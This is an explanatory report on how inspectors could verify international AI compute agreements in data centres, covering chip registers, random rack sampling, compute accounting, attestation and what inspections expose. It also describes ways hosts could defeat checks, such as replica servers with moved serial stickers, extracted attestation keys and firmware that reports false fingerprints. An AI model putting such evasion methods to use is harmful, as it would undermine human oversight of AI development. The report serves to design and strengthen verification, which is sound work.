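# What data-centre inspections could reveal about AI hardware and its weaknesses, and how access can be limited

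## What would inspectors do in an AI data centre?

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses the computers on which companies and states train AI models and run them for users. Researchers have drafted agreements under which states would limit how far or how fast AI develops, and these drafts generally call for inspectors to enter data centres and check that the limits hold. Such checking is called verification, which means establishing that a party keeps the rules it agreed to without relying on its word. Arms inspectors have done comparable work at missile plants, nuclear sites and chemical factories for decades. No one has yet inspected an AI data centre under a treaty, so the evidence on what inspectors would do comes from draft agreements, technical studies, small pilots and the arms-control record.

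The host of an inspection is the state or company whose data centre the inspectors enter. The inspecting party is the state or body that sends them or relies on their findings. Technical papers often call the host the "prover" and the inspecting party the "verifier".

### Why the proposals turn on hardware

A state that wanted to limit AI could set rules for training data, algorithms, finished models or computers. Computers are easier to check than the other three, which are information that people can copy and hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons, taken from earlier work: computing power is detectable because training needs physical sites that use a lot of electricity, excludable because a state can deny others the chips, and quantifiable because engineers can count arithmetic operations.

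AI chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They add that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and their paper contains a full draft treaty with commentary.

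Scher and colleagues base their proposed limits on the number of operations in a training run, because no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. States would ban runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need inspectors' approval. To make these limits checkable, Scher and colleagues convert them into a limit on hardware. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips together perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second, if they use a fast, low-precision number format and reach half their peak speed. At that rate, 10^22 operations take about a week and 10^24 take two years. A group of sixteen, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, is therefore too slow for a banned run to be practical. Any larger connected group would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

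This conversion holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year, so a smaller number of chips becomes worth watching. For that reason, they would restrict research into better algorithms. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several distant sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors should prioritise tracking chips over buildings, since many small data centres may come to act as one large one.

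### What the building contains

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. Engineers mount several chips in a server and stack the servers in a rack, a cabinet that can hold dozens of chips. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack, which has 72 chips, would exceed the MIRI limit.

The interconnect is the set of cables and switches that carry data between chips at high speed. Its layout matters to an inspector because training a model requires far more traffic between chips than answering users, which engineers call inference. In training, thousands of chips work on one calculation and must constantly share results. A site with slow links between its chips can therefore run existing models but cannot efficiently train a large new one.

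Power and cooling equipment takes up much of the rest of the site. It indicates how much computing the site can support, but not what kind. Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

Operators run all this through management systems, which are software and small controllers that assign jobs to chips, monitor temperatures and faults, and update firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device). Cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing and maintenance. Those logs would help an inspector identify the workload, meaning the computation a set of chips is running. They would also reveal the host's operations in more detail than a walk through the building could.

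### Kinds of inspection

An agreement would start with an inventory. Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to move its larger chip groups into declared facilities and submit a register of its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would check the chips against the register and accompany local officials during transfers. All later checks would rely on this count, so inspectors might never notice a chip that a state left off at the start. Smaller sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably manageable too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite hard below 100.

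Inspectors would then make routine visits to check whether the register is still accurate. They could recount a sample, examine seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the updates that states would send every 90 days. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, works this way and relies heavily on equipment between visits, including more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

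A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to investigate a suspected violation. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. An Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, must approve each visit by consensus. Read literally, this lets either country block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious gap in a treaty meant mainly to reassure the two about each other.

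Some proposals go further and would have inspectors stay on site permanently. The US nuclear regulator already places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. For AI, Scher and colleagues expect that chip owners could get round today's remote monitoring. Until better tools exist, they see two safe options, which are to keep people on site or to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they stay off.

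Inspectors can also stay outside and check what enters and leaves. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, about thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the plant. The equivalent at a data centre would be to check every shipment of chips, including broken ones, which the MIRI draft counts as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Gate checks would expose much less of the site than inspections inside it, and would help keep a chip register accurate. They would reveal much less about how the chips are used, because a trained model, unlike a missile, can leave the site through a cable.

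### Who would inspect

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It distinguishes mutual inspection, in which states inspect each other, from inspection by a new organisation that the treaty creates or by an existing organisation that takes on the task. Two-party treaties used mutual inspection in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with many parties used institutional inspectors in 47 per cent of cases, about ten times the two-party rate.

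Inspectors from a rival state would have a strong motive to look for cheating, but also to gather whatever other information they could. An international body would reduce that problem, and its findings would be harder to dismiss as political, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. The MIRI draft uses both models. A technical body coordinates the work, while the United States and China each run their own verification effort and receive everything that body learns.

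Private auditors are the third candidate, mostly for checking compliance with rules within one country. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used an essay of 30 November 2026 to propose independent audits and evaluators embedded in AI companies. A foreign government would have little reason to trust an auditor whom the host chose and paid, unless that government had a say in the appointment.

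### What the main proposals ask of inspectors

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, drew up an early list of ten methods. Five, such as satellite images and customs data, need little or no consent from the suspected state. Two depend on special features in the chips. The other three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At AI developers, inspectors would interview staff and audit training records. At a data centre, they would assess the size of the site and whether its hardware follows the rules. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors would probably also need chips that keep logs of their activity to detect a forbidden training run.

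Scher and Thiergart make the same distinction. They describe inspectors who would visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras so that declared chips do not leave unnoticed. They write that this "could be implemented immediately", whereas the vast majority of the other methods they reviewed need years of research first.

Article VII of the MIRI draft deals with use, and lists six methods that its technical body may combine:

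- inspectors on the site
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms on the chips themselves, including remote shutdown
- the operator's declarations of its workloads
- rerunning some declared workloads to see whether the declarations were accurate

If no combination gives enough assurance, the chips must be powered off.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would instead rely first on continuous remote monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looks wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because in the past states have hesitated to accuse a country with a powerful protector. The automatic trigger would also avoid the veto in the MIRI draft. However, their data show which arrangements states chose, and are weak evidence of which ones would catch a hidden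 training run. Grid and export figures can reasonably guide where inspectors go, but they are a poor substitute for inspections.

### The position in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research, but did not endorse inspections or any other particular method. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. One copy lists 1,171 names, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, later put the number above 1,300. IFP also recommended that Washington use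 its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Governments have moved slowly since. In September the United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China, and Beijing had not said whether it would accept when Stanciuc (2026) reported the offer in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The main American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. As of 2 December, VandeHei and Allen still reported "no new laws, no real enforcement".

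Whether inspectors could start work now depends on what they have to establish. Ansari rates physical inspection "currently deployable", the highest rating on a four-step scale, and says its main limit is the labour it requires. Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, propose much broader access in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with access to the hardware and permission to read internal messages, code and computing logs. They argue that nothing new would have to be invented, because the companies already record most of this information.

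Ansari also cites Brundage and colleagues, who are more cautious. They sort AI audits into four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors arrive at short notice, test hardware samples to destruction and monitor continuously for active deception, which they consider "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), takes a position in between. It concludes that verifying compliance with rules for data centres appears possible within a few years of serious effort, given purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked and trust.

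These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different tasks. Inspectors need people, cameras and permission to count chips and watch doors. To establish what the chips compute when a state is trying to deceive them, they need either tools that engineers are still testing or the near-total openness that Choussat and Khoja recommend. Choussat and Khoja defend that openness by arguing that rival states can already steal most of what AI companies know. The argument is plausible for research ideas, which leak through staff and publications, but a host could accept it and still refuse to let a rival study how its data centres are built and defended.

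To confirm a register or a declared workload, an inspector needs certain facts about the chips, the cabling and the running jobs. From the same aisle, the inspector will also be able to see things that are irrelevant to the agreement and that the host may have good reason to protect.

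## What information does each check need?

Inspectors need far less information to check an agreement than they could gather by walking through a data centre. Most of the claims a host might have to prove concern only equipment: whether the declared chips are there, whether any have moved, whether they are switched off, how fast the links between them are, and whether anyone has altered the monitoring devices. Inspectors can test these claims without learning what the chips compute. The exception is the claim that the chips run only declared workloads, which concerns the computation itself.

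The table sets out the least that would test each claim if the host might be trying to deceive.

| Claim | Facts needed | Facts not needed |
|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are present | Location, type, number and identifiers; proof that a sample of the chips is genuine and works | Workloads, code, model weights, cabling, site security |
| None has left or been added | The previous list, notices of transfers, a new sample; a look at racks declared to hold no AI chips | What the chips are for, who uses them |
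| They are switched off | Which chips are covered; whether power can reach them | Past workloads, software, the rest of the site's power use |
| They are linked too weakly for large-scale training | Number and type of chips in each group; top speed of every link out of the group | Content of the traffic, code, model weights |
| They run only declared workloads | Total computing time available; a record of how the host used it; tests that the record is true | Code, weights or user data in a form that inspectors can read |
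| Monitoring devices are unaltered | Identity of each device; condition of its casing, seals and firmware | The workload, other equipment in the rack |

Existing proposals agree more on counting chips than on checking how they are used. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Five would restrict the speed of links between chips, and only three would rerun declared workloads.

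### What the register would contain

Article V of the MIRI draft would require states to register every group of AI chips above the size limit, giving the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the interconnects that link them. Besides the 90-day updates, states would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

No single check uses all of these entries. To confirm that chips are present, inspectors need their location, type, quantity and identifiers, but not interconnect details. To confirm that links are too slow for training, they need interconnect details and the type and number of chips, but serial numbers add little. Checks on workloads use type and quantity, because these determine how much computing the site could have done. A state that handed over the whole register would give a rival a reasonable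 estimate of its AI capacity. It would therefore make sense to request some entries only where a check depends on them, such as interconnect details for sites declared to have slow links.

Inspectors would also need some information that Article V leaves out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how US officials or accredited auditors could check that exported chips are where the buyer says they are. Before a visit, the company would supply a rack map, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff accompanying the inspectors. The logs help because export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are at a site today. The rack map is more sensitive because it shows the hall's layout. Inspectors use it mainly to find the racks they have chosen, so a host could reasonably keep it on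 site and show it to them on arrival.

### Are the declared chips there?

Counting equipment and reading its labels is not enough to show that chips are present, as an alleged smuggling scheme involving servers made by the American company Super Micro illustrates. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a buyer in Southeast Asia sent servers on to China and filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in an audit of the warehouse in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (December 2026). Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. One defendant, a broker,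 has pleaded guilty, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). A co-founder of Super Micro denies the charges, and the third defendant is at large.

Inspectors need to know that a sampled chip works and that its identity comes from the chip itself, not a sticker. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen and then using attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. The reply shows that a particular chip is working and reveals nothing about its workload. Attestation is only as reliable as the key is secure. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so inspectors would still want to examine the hardware that gives the reply.

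Inspectors can ask for a chip by serial number to find out whether it has left. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate, so the host would not have to let anyone into the building. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so a few extra removals would cause little disruption. Avellar and Grunewald cite one group of Nvidia processors in which about nine of every 2,000 are replaced each year.

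Added chips are harder to find because they aren't in the register that inspectors sample from. Inspectors would have to look in some of the racks that the host declares to be empty or to hold ordinary computers, which would expose equipment unrelated to the agreement. The MIRI draft includes a request that states avoid keeping AI chips and unrelated computers in the same facility, which would reduce this problem.

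### Are they switched off, or too weakly linked to train a model?

Confirming that chips are off takes very little information. Inspectors identify the chips, check that no power can reach them, and use seals, cameras or their own presence to make sure it stays that way. They need no information about software or past use. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the reliable last resort, and they add that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. If the host wants to keep other machines running in the same hall, putting them on a separate power supply would help, because inspectors would not have to study those machines' power use.

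The claim about weak links also concerns what the hardware can do rather than what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything outside. The slow link could carry text answers to users, but not the traffic a bigger training run would need. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment at the edge of the group, measure the link's top speed, and make sure there was no other route out. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. The permitted speed would have to fall if developers found ways to train with less traffic between sites.

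### Do they run only declared workloads?

Checking this claim requires the most information. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must establish both that the host's declarations are true and that the host has not used its chips for anything undeclared.

For the undeclared uses, they describe a method called compute accounting. Inspectors work out how much computing the chips could have done, subtract the workloads they have confirmed, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. A site with 1,000 H100 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10^24 operations, the level above which their draft bans training, takes about 278,000 chip-hours. Inspectors could rule out such a run within the month by confirming a little over 61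 per cent of the available time. A run of 10^22 operations, where the draft begins to require approval, takes only about 2,800 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to confirm more than 99.6 per cent. A host that left a tenth of its time unexplained every month would accumulate enough for the larger run in about four months.

Testing the declarations means comparing them with evidence from the chips, for example by rerunning part of a declared workload to see whether the result matches. The computer that reruns the workload needs the host's code, data and model weights, but the inspectors do not. Baker and colleagues would send this sensitive material to a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured and checked, which would report whether the declaration holds. The evidence could come from network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing through cables, or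 from sensors that measure power use. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get round such technical checks until engineers make substantial progress, so the low exposure in the table's workload row is a target for future equipment.

### How many racks must inspectors open?

Inspectors do not have to examine every rack to test a register. If they choose racks at random, and the host cannot predict or influence the choice, a small sample will probably expose a large deception. Suppose that a site has N racks, that d of them are false, and that inspectors open n. The chance that they find at least one false rack is:

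P = 1 − [(N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

The part in square brackets is the chance that every opened rack was correctly declared. At a site with 1,000 racks where the host has misdeclared 50, for instance by replacing working chips with dummies, the first rack opened has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being correctly declared. If it is, the second has a 949 in 999 chance, and so on. After 59 racks, the chance that all were correctly declared is below 5 per cent, so inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misdeclared rack without opening the other 941.

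The size of the site makes little difference if the share of false racks is the same. With 10,000 racks, 500 of them false, opening 59 still gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. The share of false racks matters much more. With ten false racks among 1,000, opening 59 gives only a 46 per cent chance, and inspectors would have to open 258 to reach 95 per cent. With a single false rack, the chance is 5.9 per cent, and they would have to open 950.

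Random sampling therefore protects both sides well when a violation has to be large to matter, but poorly when one rack is enough, as it can be under the MIRI draft. Even if the 72 chips in an Nvidia NVL72 rack were no faster than H100s, they could complete a run of 10^24 operations in a little over five months. Repeated visits help to some extent. If inspectors opened a new random sample of 59 racks every month, and the false rack stayed where it was, they would have about a 52 per cent chance of finding it within a year, but they would also see inside roughly half of the host's racks.

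The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a false rack whenever they open one. If they mistook good replicas for real racks half the time, the 95 per cent chance in the first example would drop to about 78 per cent. Missed detections have a similar effect on searches for undeclared sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a November 2026 study, calculates how many inspections it would take to find hidden groups of chips.

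When a visit has only a 50% chance of success, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that the number doubles in some cases and more than quadruples in others.

Nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem by first deciding how large a violation they must be able to catch. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA measures its chance of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. An AI agreement would need to define an equivalent number of chips.

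Inspectors also need to plan for the different ways a host could divide the same violation. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes IAEA calculations that cover a range of cases, from a few items with gross defects to many items with smaller ones. At the 1,000-rack site, a host that wanted to divert 360 chips could empty five racks of 72 chips each or take two chips from each of 180 racks. A sample of 59 racks has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of the five empty racks, although anyone who opened one would notice. The sample would almost certainly include some of the 180, but inspectors would have to count every chip in a rack to see that two were missing.

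Sampling can also help to detect a forbidden training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that a single inspected chip could expose the whole run. He calculates that inspectors would have to sample 60 chips a year from a host with 100,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10^26 operations within 30 days of its end. The number rises to 771 for a run of 10^25 operations and to about 24,000 for one the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 model from 2020. If several hosts each contributed a few chips to a shared run, inspectors would have to sample all the hosts as if they were one, which takes many more inspections.

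### Opening random racks to check for tampering

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests using random selection to narrow the purpose of a visit as well as its extent. Remote monitoring would provide evidence of how the host uses its chips. Inspectors would visit only the largest sites and open randomly chosen chips or racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring functions. They would have no reason to examine workloads or tour the rest of the building.

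The procedure could be simple. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a version in which inspectors name a random sample of chips by their identifiers, the operator gives access to them, and the inspectors look for signs of tampering. Baker recommends short notice and random timing, which leave the host less time to repair or replace anything it has altered.

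According to Shavit, an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, but most ways of doing so cause damage that is very hard to hide from a later physical inspection. He would also let the host send the sampled chips to a neutral site, after removing storage and other sensitive parts, which would suit a host that did not want foreign inspectors in its data centre. The inspectors could not then see where the chips had been installed or what was connected to them, so off-site examination is better suited to detecting tampering than to checking links or finding added chips.

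Finding a monitoring device intact proves little if the host can make it give false readings without tampering with it. With today's monitoring, inspectors who open random racks can therefore confirm a register of chips, but not what the chips have been doing.

Unique chip identifiers would make these checks more reliable. They let inspectors choose a particular chip, so the host cannot offer a convenient substitute, and they prevent a host from showing the same chip at two sites. Inspectors can also compare the host's register with the manufacturer's records. Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. If each buyer and seller then recorded transfers, investigators could trace a missing chip to its last recorded holder. A host could keep most identifiers cryptographically sealed and reveal only those that inspectors draw.

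All this requires identifiers that are difficult to copy or move. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, which is better than a label on the server, and inspectors can read it both physically and through software. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making identifiers hard to fake as an unsolved problem. One option is to engrave them during manufacture. Another is a physical unclonable function, a component that turns tiny random differences between chips into a fingerprint. Researchers still need to find out how secure these methods are and whether they would slow the chips down. Even an identifier that can't be faked is useful only if someone has recorded the chip it belongs to.

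## What could inspectors learn from the installed hardware?

Satellite images, building permits and company announcements already show rivals where many of the largest data centres are and roughly how much computing they contain. Letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre therefore harms the host only through what they learn beyond this.

An inspection could expose the secrets of four parties. The state may want to hide its total computing capacity and how it obtained its chips. The operator, which runs the building, wants to protect its engineering and its costs. The tenant, an AI company that rents the chips, may not want competitors to know how much computing it has or when it is training a model. The chips also contain secrets of their designer, which may be a foreign company that never agreed to the inspection.

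### What is already public

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes an open database of large AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46 per cent of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

One research group estimates a data centre's computing capacity from satellite images of its roof. The group counts the cooling units and fans, calculates how much heat they can remove, and infers how much power the computers draw. It then divides this by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the server and other equipment, to get the number of chips. The group expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. In the United States, it can also use air-quality permits, which list backup generators, and permit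 applications, which sometimes include blueprints.

The same approach works for Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that draws about 170 megawatts and has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It cites colour distortions around moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside as evidence that the buildings were operating.

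Outside observers are less sure which chips a site contains. They usually infer this from what the owner had bought by the time the building opened. For instance, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assumes a mix of four types of Google TPU and estimates that the site's 237 megawatts support computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100s. That is about 1.8 times as much computing per megawatt as at Horinger, so a rival that knew only a site's power could badly misjudge its capacity.

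The tenant is often secret too. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists the Chinese company ByteDance only as the possible owner and user of the chips at another large site in Inner Mongolia. Satellites might also miss sites smaller than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten give as the limit of reliable detection.

Public data also cover ownership and trade. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate where chips go. Governments and companies can also buy further information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a model of data-centre activity that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells.

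Keeping a large site's existence and approximate size secret is therefore a weak reason to refuse an inspection. However, American sites are better documented than Chinese ones, because most of the database covers the United States and many American local governments put permits online. The United States would probably learn more about China's hardware from an exchange of visits than China would learn about America's.

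The table lists the forms of access from the least to the most intrusive.

| Access | What it adds to public knowledge | Whose secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Walking the aisles | Racks in use, empty space, general type of equipment | Operator, state |
| Reading labels and serial numbers | Exact chip types, suppliers, purchase routes | State, operator |
| Tracing cables | How many chips can train one model together | Operator, tenant |
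| Reading power and cooling figures | When the chips work and how hard | Tenant, operator |
| Querying firmware | Identity and software version of each chip | Operator, tenant |
| Opening a server | Custom parts and who made them | Chip designer, operator, state |
| Imaging a sample chip | Circuit layout, possible hidden functions | Chip designer |

### Aisles, labels and serial numbers

Inspectors who walk the aisles can count the racks and see how many are empty, which outside analysts have to guess. For one Horinger building still under construction, Epoch AI multiplies the reported chip capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district. Empty racks with power and cooling already in place would also show how quickly the host could expand. Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors take photographs stamped with the time and location, which specialists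 could later search for details the auditors missed.

Labels show the exact chip type, which removes one of the largest uncertainties in the public estimates. They also show serial numbers, which investigators can match to the manufacturer's sales records to learn how the host obtained its chips.

A single machine can reveal part of a supply route. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) quotes a spokesman for Gigabyte, the server's maker, as saying that it had originally gone to Malaysia. A full list of serial numbers from a Chinese data centre could show American investigators which dealers had supplied it despite export controls. The trade may be large. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that about half a billion dollars' worth of servers went to China in three weeks of 2025.

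A state that had obtained chips this way would have good reason to withhold their serial numbers, even if it kept to every limit in the AI agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make the problem worse, because it relies on several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors to find chips. Inspectors with both these records and the serial numbers could reconstruct much of the host's supply network, although a forged or transferred label would lead them to the wrong buyer.

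### Cables, power and firmware

Inspectors could count the chips to learn how much computing power a site has, and examine the cables to learn how many of those chips can work on one model. Baker and colleagues give typical speeds of around a terabyte a second for links between neighbouring chips and around 100 gigabytes a second for links between servers. Inspectors could follow the cables from a server to the switches to see which chips share the fastest links and how the operator joins them into larger groups. They would then know whether the site could train one very large model or only several smaller ones.

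A complete wiring plan would also show a competitor how the operator had solved an expensive engineering problem. Inspectors rarely need the full plan. For example, if the host claims that its groups have only slow links to the outside, inspectors can check the connections at the edge of each group without examining the wiring inside it.

Power readings show how much electricity a building consumed hour by hour, whereas a satellite image shows how much heat it could remove. Chips draw more power when they are busy, so a detailed log would show how heavily the host used them and when large jobs started and stopped. If the building had a single tenant, a competitor could use the log to date the tenant's training runs. Cooling figures reveal much the same, because nearly all the electricity the computers use becomes heat.

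Inspectors can query firmware by sending a request to the chip, which returns its model, identity and software version. They can also ask for a fingerprint of the firmware and compare it with the manufacturer's reference value. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may not trust the manufacturer, and suggest that the two sides could create the reference together by simulating a correct start-up. Even then, malicious firmware might report a false fingerprint, because in these checks the firmware measures itself. An inventory of software versions would also help an attacker choose a target.

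Some hosts will soon have to share this kind of information with their supplier. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software as a check against smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Avellar and Grunewald add that Nvidia is developing a way to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal. If Nvidia shared its data with the US government, American inspectors would learn less from querying firmware at these companies than at a site full of Huawei chips.

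### From hardware to computing capacity

With the number of chips, their type and some evidence of how heavily the host uses them, a rival can estimate how much computing a site has done:

C = N × s × u × t

N is the number of chips, s is the peak number of operations that each can perform per second, u is the average share of that peak that they reach, and t is the time in seconds. As an illustration, a site with 1,000 racks of 72 chips has 72,000 chips. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

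72,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 operations

A mistake about the chip or its use changes the result proportionally. The next table keeps the number of chips and the 90-day period fixed.

| Peak speed of each chip (operations a second) | 20% utilised | 40% utilised | 60% utilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10^15 | 0.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 1 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
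| 2 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is twelve times the lowest. An analyst who knows the product name can still easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI warns that Nvidia normally advertises speeds that assume "sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure but does not apply to most work. Confusing GB200 units with B200 chips would cause an error of the same size, because each unit contains two chips. A rack with 36 GB200 units therefore has 72 chips.

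Some checks don't need this precision. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than 50 times the 10^24 operations at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run, so inspectors could tell that the site was capable of a violation without knowing exactly which chips it had. The difference between the lowest and highest figures would matter much more to a rival wanting to know how advanced the host's next model might be. Compute accounting does need the precision, because it starts from the site's total capacity.

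If the host designs its own chips, it could also understate their speed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a new chip's speed by comparing it with a familiar chip, without access to the new chip's design. A precise figure might require taking the chip apart.

### Opening a server

Inspectors who look inside a server can see its circuit boards, memory, network cards and cooling parts. In a custom machine, these show what the designers thought worth paying for, such as more memory per chip or faster links between chips. Inspectors can also see who made the parts, which could help a rival government decide which exports to restrict next.

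A competitor can learn this about chips on the open market without an inspection. According to heise online's *Surprise*, the Canadian research firm TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, ground down its processor and found technology from TSMC, which was not supposed to be making chips for Huawei. TechInsights later took apart several samples of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C and found processor parts from TSMC and components from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

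A well-funded rival would learn little about chips like these by opening a server, though it might learn how the operator had modified the machine. The host has much more to lose if the designer has never sold the chip and uses it only in its own data centres, because an inspector could then be the first outsider to examine it.

### Comparing a chip with its design

Inspectors might want to look inside a chip if they relied on it to log its own activity. Its designer or manufacturer could have added a hidden function, known as a hardware Trojan, that left some workloads out of the logs. To look for one, specialists would remove the chip's layers, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design files. This destroys the chip, so they could examine only a sample of the chips.

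*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, describes a test of the method on four older and simpler chips. One group of researchers created ten mismatches between each chip and its design file, and another group tried to find them. The chips contained about 3.4 million cells in total, each a small block of transistors that performs a basic function. The second group found 37 of the 40 mismatches. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, made with a 28-nanometre process, where the method also produced 360 false alarms.

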